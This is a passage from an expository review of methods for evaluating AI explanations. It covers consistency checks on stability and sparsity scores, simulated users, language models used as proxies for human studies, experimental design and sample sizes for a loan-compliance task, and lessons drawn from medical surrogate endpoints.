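Studies with people have so far left most questions about stability and sparsity open. Two cheaper options are to test whether a score behaves consistently and to have a program do the user's task with the explanation. Consistency tests can expose a bad score, but passing them doesn't show that a score measures anything useful. Tests with programs come closer to measuring usefulness, but a task may be easy or hard for a program for different reasons than it is for a person.

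### Testing the score itself

There are usually no known correct explanations to check a score against, so *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) looks for two kinds of failure. A score should barely change when the input or model changes too little to matter, because otherwise noise determines which explanation method ranks highest. It should change clearly when the input or model is severely disrupted, because otherwise it can't depend much on either.

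Their software, MetaQuantus, starts by altering a picture or the weights of the network that classifies it. A minor change, such as noise of at most 0.001 per pixel, leaves the predicted class the same. A disruptive change, such as noise of up to 1 per pixel, gives a different class. The program then explains the original class again, recomputes the score, and calculates four numbers between 0 and 1:

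| | Minor change | Disruptive change |
|---|---|---|
| Did the scores shift? | Average p-value | 1 minus the average p-value |
| Did the order change? | Share of cases where a method keeps its rank | Share of cases where the score gets worse |

A low p-value means that the scores before and after the change differ more consistently than chance would explain. The overall result is the average of the four numbers, and 1 is perfect. A useful benchmark is 0.5, the overall result for a score that returned the same number for every explanation. It would get 1 for both entries under "minor change" and 0 for both under "disruptive change".

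Hedström and colleagues tested two stability scores and two sparsity scores on four image datasets, one of which consists of handwritten digits pasted onto small photographs.

| Score | ImageNet | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Digits on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz ratio | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Gini index | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
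| Entropy | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The stability scores did better than the sparsity scores on every collection except ImageNet. The Gini index and entropy came last, and entropy was hardly better than the useless constant score. Hedström and colleagues suggest that stability scores may cope well because they already average or search over random changes. The researchers are not surprised that formulas as simple as the Gini index and entropy did worst.

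However, entropy's poor result comes partly from the test. Entropy's average p-values were very low, between 0.01 and 0.22, but the methods kept their entropy ranks in more than 99% of cases after minor changes, and someone choosing between methods needs only the ranks. The test is sensitive to consistent shifts, however small, so if noise raised the entropy of almost every map by a negligible amount, the p-value would be close to zero. A score that moved up and down at random would do better, because its p-values would average about 0.5.

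The test for disruptive changes also assumes that a good score should get worse when the model breaks. This is reasonable for faithfulness but not for stability. If somebody scrambled the coefficients in the bank's linear model, the gradient would still be the same for every applicant, and a Lipschitz ratio of 0 would still be correct. MetaQuantus would penalize the score for staying at 0.

The two stability scores disagreed about the effect of disruption. In one of the two tests on MNIST, the Lipschitz ratio got worse in 79% of cases and maximum sensitivity in only 1%. The formulas may be responsible, because this version of maximum sensitivity divides by the size of the input. Heavy noise in a picture can therefore improve the score even if the explanation changes as much as before.

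Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable score is not necessarily a valid one. The Gini index would be just as consistent if every reader did better with dense explanations. MetaQuantus is therefore most useful for rejecting scores, such as one that ranks methods differently each time someone adds invisible noise.

### Scores that disagree

A score can be consistent and still contradict another score for the same property. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, compared eight explanation methods on ImageNet pictures using six common scores. Integrated Gradients ranked first on the deletion score, which removes pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. It ranked seventh on each of the other five, including the insertion score, which adds the pixels back in the same order.

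Scores can disagree even when none of them is faulty. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that any two of three popular faithfulness measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, test a short list of features. Sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when only the listed features are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when they are removed.

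These can conflict. Suppose a lender scores a couple by the higher of their two incomes, plus 0.3 if they have savings. Both partners earn 1 and they have savings, so their score is 1.3. One explanation names only the first partner's income, and another names only the savings.

| Feature named | Score if the lender sees only this feature | Score without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| First income | 1.0 | 1.3 |
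| Savings | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The explanation that names the income does better on sufficiency, because the income alone preserves most of the score. The one that names the savings does better on comprehensiveness, because the second income fully replaces the first, but nothing replaces the savings. Both results are correct, and the paper traces such conflicts to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. It describes eight existing measures in terms of these choices. Someone who wants to know whether stability or sparsity is worth some loss of faithfulness therefore has to decide first which kind of faithfulness they mean.

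### When sparsity changes the other scores

Vandersmissen and Oramas also found that sparsity can significantly affect an explanation's other scores. It could affect average drop, one of their scores, through the formula, which multiplies every pixel by its attribution and measures how far the model's confidence falls on the resulting image. A smaller fall counts as better. If a map puts all its weight on a few scattered pixels, the resulting image is almost black, and the model will probably fail to recognise it even if those pixels were the most important ones.

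The results fit this account. The average drop was about 97% for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which produce fine-grained maps, but only 15% for Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps cover larger areas. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in faithfulness, but average drop cannot separate those from the effect of the area covered. If a study uses average drop to measure faithfulness and finds that sparse explanations are less faithful, its faithfulness scores may simply reflect sparsity.

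Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless method, shows the flaw more clearly at the opposite extreme. It returns the same map for every picture, with full weight everywhere except the top left corner. Multiplying a picture by this map hardly changes the picture, so the average drop should be close to zero.

Fake-CAM also gets a perfect stability score, despite being useless as an explanation. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023) compared nine methods, including Fake-CAM, on 50 pictures. Fake-CAM's Lipschitz ratio was 0 however the researchers altered the pictures. Plain gradients had a ratio of 0.64 when the alterations were random and 10.51 when the researchers chose alterations that would lower the model's output, so their score depended heavily on the kind of alteration.

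Xu-Darme and colleagues propose a stability score that takes the model into account. They use each explanation to predict the model's output for nearby pictures, by multiplying each pixel's change by its attribution and adding the results to the original output. For two similar pictures, they compare the predictions from the two explanations for the picture halfway between them. By this score, Fake-CAM was the worst of the nine methods, at 3.70 under random changes. The next worst scored 0.61, and plain gradients scored 0.00.

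The new score solves one of the problems with the two couples whose lender looks only at the higher income, because it doesn't penalise the gradient for correctly switching from one income to the other. Halfway between couple A (1.01, 1.00) and couple B (1.00, 1.01), both partners earn 1.005, and the gradient from either couple predicts an output of 1.01 − 0.005 = 1.005. But an explanation that gives everyone weights of (0.5, 0.5) also gets a perfect result for this pair, because it predicts 1.01 from either couple. Both predictions are wrong, but the score measures only whether they agree with each other, not whether they match the model, so it still needs a faithfulness test beside it.

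### Stable maps that say nothing about the prediction

A good explanation should differ between a classifier's possible outputs, since the pixels that make a picture look like a cat are usually not the ones that make it look like a dog. Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025) distinguish this property, target sensitivity, from stability in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*.

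Stability and target sensitivity are both calculated from the singular values of a matrix that holds the attribution maps for all the outputs side by side, each map scaled to add up to 1. The singular values measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Stability is 1 divided by the largest singular value, so it is high when a method cannot turn modest outputs into very large attributions. Target sensitivity is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

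Take a picture with four pixels and two classes:

| Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Stability | Target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| (½, ½, 0, 0) | (0, 0, ½, ½) | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The two methods are equally stable, but only the second distinguishes a cat from a dog. Stability here does not involve altering the picture, so it is different from the stability that a Lipschitz ratio measures.

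Maess and colleagues multiplied the two numbers to get a combined score and compared it with entropy and a version of the deletion score. They tested SmoothGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. Each has a setting that makes its maps smoother. For relevance propagation on ImageNet, the combined score was best at a setting of 0.04. Entropy and deletion were both best at 0.3, a setting whose maps the paper elsewhere uses as an example of low target sensitivity.

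Entropy can also give noisy maps good scores. Among the SmoothGrad settings, the one with the least smoothing had the best entropy score on both datasets, although its maps were visibly noisy. If random noise produces a few very strong pixels, they make up most of the total, and the rest of the noise becomes negligible by comparison. A reader cannot tell from a good sparsity score whether the model relied on a few pixels or the method produced a few random spikes.

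Testing on more data does not settle which score to use. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, applied a large set of scores to eight datasets. They found that different scores seem to measure different properties, and that results on one dataset do not necessarily apply to another. They recommend recomputing the scores for each use. This is good advice for someone who already knows which property matters, but it doesn't help anyone decide which one does.

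### Training a program to do the task

Instead of recruiting people to test whether an explanation is useful, a researcher can have a program perform the user's task. In 2022, Valerie Chen and colleagues proposed a general way to do this, called SimEvals. For each case, the researcher collects the correct answer and everything a participant would see, such as the input, the explanation and perhaps the prediction. The researcher then trains a machine-learning model on some of these cases and tests it on the rest. If the model answers more accurately with one kind of explanation than with another, the first kind contains more useful information for the task.

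Chen and colleagues applied this approach to forward simulation, counterfactual reasoning and finding faults in a model. They report that the simulations could identify which explanations would help people. Nofshin and colleagues used the same approach with their decision trees. The approach suits a property like sparsity because a researcher can test dozens of versions of an explanation before choosing a few for a study with people.

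A simulated user's accuracy shows whether the answer can be worked out from the information on the screen, but people may not work it out the same way, or at all. For example, a program can learn to predict the bank's decision by adding up the applicant's SHAP values. If a faulty method swapped the values for income (10) and debt (−15), the total would not change and the program would still correctly predict a refusal, but the applicant would read that her income counted against her and her debt in her favour.

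The program can also miss the main benefit of a sparse explanation, which is that it takes people less effort to read. A trained model can process 50 attributions as easily as five, and with enough examples it learns to ignore the unhelpful ones. The test will therefore tend to favour longer explanations or show no difference. To make the number of features matter, the researcher has to limit what the program can use, as Nofshin and colleagues did. But then the result depends on her assumption about how much people can take in, which the experiment was supposed to measure.

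A simulated user's failure is usually more informative than its success. If a well-trained program cannot do the task from an explanation, the explanation probably omits the necessary information or makes it very hard to extract. People are unlikely to do better unless they have information the program lacks, such as a loan officer's knowledge that a local employer is about to close. Simulated users are therefore a reasonable way to discard bad explanations before a study with people.

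### Asking language models instead

Language models can read the same instructions as a human participant, so they need no training for each task. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five published human studies and ran them on 14 models that can process both text and images. They compared each model's ranking of the explanations with the human ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

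| Task | What the study compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a medical model | Dashboards about the data, the model or both | 0.57 |
| Learning a rule | Counterfactual, causal or no explanations | 0.71 |
| Estimating someone's income | Advice with similar cases, advice with attributions, or no advice | 0.67 |
| Judging ways to get a loan | Plans that require larger or smaller changes | 0.51 |
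| Choosing a film | Five reasons for a recommendation, or none | 0.76 |

All 14 models had a positive average correlation with the human order across the five studies, and the overall mean was 0.65. This is encouraging, but three of the studies compared only three options, where even a random order would give a positive correlation half the time and a perfect one a sixth of the time. In the rule-learning study, eight models matched the human order exactly, whereas guessing would produce two or three matches. That is a real improvement on chance, but the models probably share much of their training data, so they are not 14 independent tests.

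The loan study instead measures whether the models were less willing to follow plans that required larger changes. Kenny and colleagues did not have the original materials, so they created 200 plans from another dataset. All the models were less willing to follow the plans with larger changes, as people had been in the original study. But people's willingness was only moderately related to the size of the change, so a correlation of 1 would not mean perfect agreement with them.

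### When does the ranking survive?

Kenny and colleagues do not expect a language model to reproduce people's actual scores. They give a condition under which it will still rank two explanations correctly. Write H₁ and H₂ for people's average results with each explanation, and e₁ and e₂ for the amounts by which the language model's results differ from them. The order stays the same if

|e₁ − e₂| < |H₁ − H₂|

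Whether a language model ranks two kinds of explanation in the same order as people depends only on the difference between its two errors. In the human study of rule learning, people got 63.6% right with counterfactual explanations and 61.4% with causal ones, a gap of 2.2 percentage points. If a model's accuracy is 20 points higher than people's with counterfactual explanations and 21 points higher with causal ones, it scores 83.6% and 82.4%, and the order is still correct. If the second error is 23 points instead, it scores 84.4% with causal explanations and the order reverses. The order is always correct when the errors differ by less than the human gap, but it is also correct when they differ by more, if the difference favors counterfactual explanations.

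A researcher cannot check this condition without the human averages, and if she had those, she wouldn't need the language model. She can only guess from similar studies whether the gap is likely to be large. Running the model more often does not help. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 samples reproduced about 93% of the pairwise comparisons in a model's full results, and 300 samples about 97%. These figures show how quickly a model's ranking stabilizes, but that ranking may still differ from the human one.

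Consistent with that condition, agreement was least certain for the medical dashboards, where the human groups differed only slightly. Only five of the 14 models had a 95% interval entirely above zero, and two recent Claude models ranked the dashboards largely in reverse (−0.5), even though both had matched the human order exactly for rule learning and income. Kenny and colleagues found that models struggled to interpret the information and learn from feedback on earlier attempts. A model's agreement with people on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will agree with them on another.

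In another task, the models had to identify people's professions from short biographies. The models did so well without advice that explanations had little room to help. Kenny and colleagues moved this task to an appendix and used only the income task in their main results. Their reason is sound, but leaving out a task after seeing how the models did on it may make the approach look more dependable than it is. A researcher with a new task would have to notice this problem in advance, for example by testing the model without any explanation.

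These results provide little evidence about stability or sparsity, because the studies mostly compared different types of explanation. The income task compared attributions with similar cases and with no advice, but not with shorter or more stable attributions. The closest test of sparsity was whether the language models preferred loan plans that changed fewer features. Kenny and colleagues left that analysis out of their main results because of inconsistencies between the datasets.

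Kenny and colleagues recommend their approach mainly for explanations that differ greatly in form. People's results would probably differ much less, if at all, between two versions of the same attribution, one with five bars and one with eight. A small difference in the language model's error between the two versions would then be enough to reverse their order, for example if the extra bars helped the model slightly more than they help people.

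## How can a property be tested for a particular task?

Consistency checks and simulated users can weed out bad explanations, but they can't show whether a sparser or more stable explanation helps its readers. In a position paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues propose testing this separately for each task, an approach they call "task-grounded objective evaluation". Researchers would test with people whether explanations with better sparsity or stability scores lead to better results on the task, and use the score as a proxy metric only if they do. The proposal is only a sketch, but earlier experiments suggest how to carry it out and which mistakes to avoid.

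### Why test each task separately?

Moshkovitz and colleagues object that researchers improve scores without checking whether they relate to people's work. They call the resulting metrics "mathematically precise but practically meaningless". They also expect different jobs to need different properties, and suggest robustness for regulatory auditing and fast computation for interactive debugging. The suggestion about auditing is untested, and in the alien experiment faithful explanations, not stable ones, helped people catch a forbidden feature.

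The position paper answers three objections to its wider call to set clear goals before developing more new methods. The first is that current methods are too flawed to build foundations on. The second is that quick, informal work helps practitioners now. The paper's questionnaire gives this some support, since 26 of 34 people said that explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly, although satisfied users may have been more likely to respond. The third is that theory can follow practice, as it did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in its improving predictions, while explainability has no comparable measure.

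There is a good case for keeping general-purpose scores as debugging tools. A developer who has just changed her code can't recruit participants the same afternoon, but she can run LIME twice on one loan application and see whether the attributions agree. She can also replace the model's trained weights with random ones and check that the explanation changes, a test described in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023). An explanation that fails either check is probably faulty whatever the reader's task. But if two methods pass both checks, a Gini index of 0.7 instead of 0.6 is no reason to prefer one to the other. Moshkovitz and colleagues also want to keep the existing metrics, as a complement to studies with people.

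### What is the right answer?

Suppose a bank wants its loan officers to notice when the model has used an applicant's gender, and is considering shorter explanations. For each application, an officer decides whether to refer it to the compliance team. The experimenter first settles whether any change in the score counts as a violation, or only a change in the decision. She can then find the right answer as in any forbidden-feature task, by changing the applicant's gender and running the model again. She also needs a model that uses gender for only some applicants, because the bank's linear model always uses it and officers would soon learn to refer every application.

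This definition misses discrimination through other features. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people to judge whether applicants would repay small loans on time. The participants saw predictions from models trained on data that the researchers had skewed against women. Some models used gender directly, while others used the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. About three in five participants also saw attributions calculated from the model's weights.

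The attributions helped people recognise that the model was unfair when it used gender, but not when it used the university, and they made people's decisions less fair in both cases. Goyal and colleagues measured fairness by dividing the acceptance rate for women by the rate for men. The model accepted 40% of the women and 60% of the men, a ratio of 0.67. People who saw attributions accepted fewer women than people who did not, so their ratio was lower. Their decisions were also more accurate, so measuring only accuracy would have made the explanations look successful.

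After the first ten applications, the researchers told participants about the model's bias, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. For the models that used the university, people with attributions then noticed the unfairness more often and made fairer decisions. Nobody had asked them to look for unfairness before then, so loan officers told to check for it might have done better from the start. But an officer who doesn't know that a college admits only women can't learn it from an attribution, however sparse or stable. If the bank wants to catch this kind of discrimination, it has to count such cases as violations and give its officers the missing information.

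### Changing sparsity and nothing else

The next step is to write down why the property should help. An officer with two minutes per file might overlook the bar for gender among ten others, so a shorter chart could help her find it. If this is the reason, the benefit should disappear when gender is always the top bar, and the bank could put it there instead of shortening the chart. Stability needs a different experiment, in which officers compare pairs of similar applicants.

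It is harder to vary sparsity without also changing faithfulness. The sparse explanations in the alien experiment, for example, often left out the forbidden feature. One solution is to give the long explanation errors of the same size. Take the eleven-feature model with one large weight and ten small ones, including gender, and let each feature be yes or no:

| | Large feature | Gender | Nine other features | Mean squared error |
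|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chart | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 each | 0 |
| Short chart | 0.5 | 0.05 | left out | 0.0056 |
| Long chart | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 each | 0.0056 |

The errors are calculated assuming that each feature is equally likely to be on or off and that each explanation comes with its best constant. The short and long charts predict the model equally well on average, and both give the correct attribution for gender, so if officers do better with the short chart, it is because it is short. The experiment should also include the exact chart, which the bank would otherwise use. Comparing it with the long chart shows whether errors in the other nine features matter for this task.

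All the charts should have the same colours, scale and order of features. In charts for applications where the model didn't use gender, another small feature should take its place, or officers could tell whether the model used gender by counting the bars.

Two more groups serve as controls. One sees the application and the model's decision without an explanation, which shows how well officers can do by guessing or from experience. The other sees a chart with random numbers. This second group is worth including because a chart can change people's behaviour even if it contains no information. In the Airbnb experiment by Dinu and colleagues, people shown random bars did better on one dataset than people shown real weights.

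At the other extreme, Im and colleagues gave one group an "oracle" explanation designed to give away the answer. In one task, people with machine-learning experience chose the better of two image classifiers. They were right 67.8% of the time without explanations and 75.6% with the oracle's highlighting, but the difference was not significant. If an oracle shows no clear benefit, either the task or the instructions leave no room for an explanation to help, or the experiment is too small to detect the benefit. The bank can test an oracle in a pilot study, after using simulated users to discard any chart from which a program can't recover the answer.

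### How many people does it take?

Suppose officers refer the right applications 70% of the time with the long chart, and the bank would adopt the short one if it raised this to 80%. The experimenter accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gives the standard formula for comparing two percentages, with an example about ankle surgery. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two success rates and p for their average. The number of answers needed in each group is

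n = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With 0.8 and 0.7, this is (1.96 × √0.375 + 0.84 × √0.37)² / 0.01, or about 293.

The formula is for independent answers, such as 293 people giving one answer each. If each officer judges 30 applications, her answers are correlated, because a careful officer gets more of them right than a careless one. The usual correction is to multiply the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. If ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 3.9. The experimenter then needs about 1,143 answers per group, which takes 39 people, or 195 people for five groups.

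The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption worth estimating in a pilot study, because the required group size depends heavily on it. The bank would need 24 people per group if the correlation were 0.05 and 67 if it were 0.2. At 0.1, even with 100 applications per person instead of 30, it would need 32 people per group, and no number of applications would bring that below 30. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 75% to 80%, would take 143 people per group.

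Many experiments on explanations are far smaller. Judging by its published margins of error, the study by Im and colleagues had about six people per group in the classifier task, with 15 answers each. On the same assumptions, an experiment with groups of that size could reliably detect a rise from 68% to 93%, but not a much smaller one. The researchers acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect very small improvements, but it could also have missed quite large ones, including a real benefit from the oracle.

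### Opinions and simplified tasks can mislead

Asking officers which chart they prefer, or asking members of the public to predict the model's output, would be much easier. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested both shortcuts with photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers by showing either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

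In the simplified task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would answer. In the real task, people judged the food themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's answers and explanations. Everyone in these two groups used both kinds of explanation.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the food |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the AI with similar plates more | 58% | 35% |
| Preferred the AI with similar plates | 62% | 37% |
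| Correct when the AI erred, similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. In the real task, most people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the similar plates. A designer who relied on those opinions would have chosen the explanation that left more mistakes uncorrected. In the simplified task, people were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation, so only their opinions would have led her to the better one.

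Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can skip it when making their own decision. They may then follow the AI to avoid working through a list of ingredients. When the researchers asked 11 other people to do the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as in the simplified task. Thinking aloud probably made them pay more attention to the explanations, so the bank should interview its officers after the experiment rather than during it.

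The study has limits as a guide to attributions. Its explanations differed in form, not in sparsity or stability. Overall accuracy in the real task did not differ significantly between them. The difference in how often people caught the AI's mistakes is based on only three AI errors per person for each kind of explanation, though the researchers say they repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

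Judging whether the model used gender is a compliance officer's real task, but it is a simplified task for a loan officer, who might notice the violation and still follow the model. An experiment with loan officers should therefore measure which loans they approve. Their opinions of the charts are still worth collecting, since they may ignore a chart they dislike, but those opinions don't establish which chart works better.

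### How a more realistic test changed the result

Even an experiment with real experts on nearly their real task can mislead. In *How can I choose an explainer* (2021), professional fraud analysts reviewed an online shop's payments that its model was unsure about. Seeing the model's risk score made them faster but much less accurate, and adding explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with the same three analysts and a more realistic design in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*.

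Half of the payments in the original study were fraudulent, whereas the new study kept the actual rate of 15%. It also let analysts pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers added random explanations and explanations with irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

They replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue that the shop lost through wrong decisions. After consulting the analysts, they assumed that approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs the shop $300, and that rejecting a genuine one costs $80, because half the customers will pay another way and only a tenth will leave for good. A missed fraud therefore costs almost four times as much as a false alarm of the same value. The table shows the results for 500 payments in each condition.

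| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
| Also TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% |
| Also LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% |
| Also random explanations | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% |
| Also irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% |

The risk score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Most of the time saved came from passing fewer payments on, since each payment passed on counted as ten extra minutes. None of the three real explanation methods significantly reduced the losses or improved accuracy, and two of them, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, made the analysts significantly slower. Analysts were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone, but their decisions were no better.

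LIME had both the highest accuracy and the greatest losses. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they show how ranking explanations by accuracy can give the opposite order to ranking them by losses. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because, with 15% fraud, someone who approved every payment would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

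Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change affected the result. The conditions also came in a fixed order, with explanations last, and the analysts may have improved with practice or learned to ignore the explanations. Three people are too few to represent fraud analysts in general, although they were the organisation's only analysts. A bank with only a few loan officers has the same problem. It can assign applications to the charts at random, as this study did, so that every officer uses every chart, but the results will apply mainly to those officers.

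Using a realistic rate of violations also affects the sample size. If the bank cares about the share of violations that officers catch, each group's 293 answers must all come from applications with a violation. If 15% of applications have one, each group must judge about 1,950 applications, before correcting for repeated answers. A reasonable compromise is to compare the charts first on a set with many violations, then test the better one at the real rate.

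### When can a score replace the experiment?

If the short chart performs better, the bank might want to use sparsity as a proxy metric and choose its next explanation without another experiment. Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades with surrogate endpoints. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for directly measuring how a patient feels, functions or survives. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for strokes that might take years to occur.

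A surrogate can be closely related to the outcome and still mislead. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and certain drugs suppress the extra beats. *Reactive oxygen species-targeted therapeutic interventions for atrial fibrillation* recounts that the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the drugs for this reason. The trial enrolled 1,498 patients and stopped early, after following them for an average of ten months. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that patients who took the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those who took a placebo.

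Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, explain such failures by separating the question of whether patients with a better surrogate do better from the question of whether treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. Answering the second question takes several randomised trials, and the two answers can be very different. Breast cancer patients who have no tumour left after drug treatment later have events such as relapse or death at less than half the rate of patients who still have a tumour. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the disappearance of tumours explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events.

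In the bank example, applications are like patients and changes to the explanation are like treatments. Assigning officers to explanation methods at random keeps easy applications from making sparsity look useful. But even if officers do better with methods that give sparser explanations, that doesn't show that increasing sparsity would help.

Suppose officers catch 60% of violations with a method that uses 20 features, 70% with one that uses ten and 80% with one that uses five. Sparsity correlates almost perfectly with the officers' performance, but the third method may have done best because it reports gender most accurately. If a developer then cuts the first method's list to its five largest attributions, its sparsity score will match the third method's, but gender will often drop off the list, and officers will catch fewer violations than before.

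People may also compensate when an explanation lacks the property. Buyse and colleagues point out that doctors often give stronger treatment to patients whose tumours have not disappeared, which can hide the difference between two initial treatments. Similarly, an officer with a long, confusing chart may read the file more carefully and reach the right answer anyway.

A proven surrogate can stop predicting the outcome when treatments change. Across ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease got worse explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. Across 22 later trials, when patients had more treatments available afterwards, it explained 46%. A sparsity score that works for SHAP on one credit model may likewise fail for a new method or a model with more features.

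The bank therefore needs to compare explanations in several experiments, with different models and different ways of making the explanations sparser. It can use some of the experiments to estimate how much accuracy changes with sparsity, then check whether that estimate predicts the results for models and applications it has set aside. A dozen experiments, each comparing two charts with 39 people per chart, would take 936 people. This might be worthwhile for a company that supplies explanations to many lenders and has to choose new ones every year. A bank that chooses only once can run a single experiment and use the result directly.
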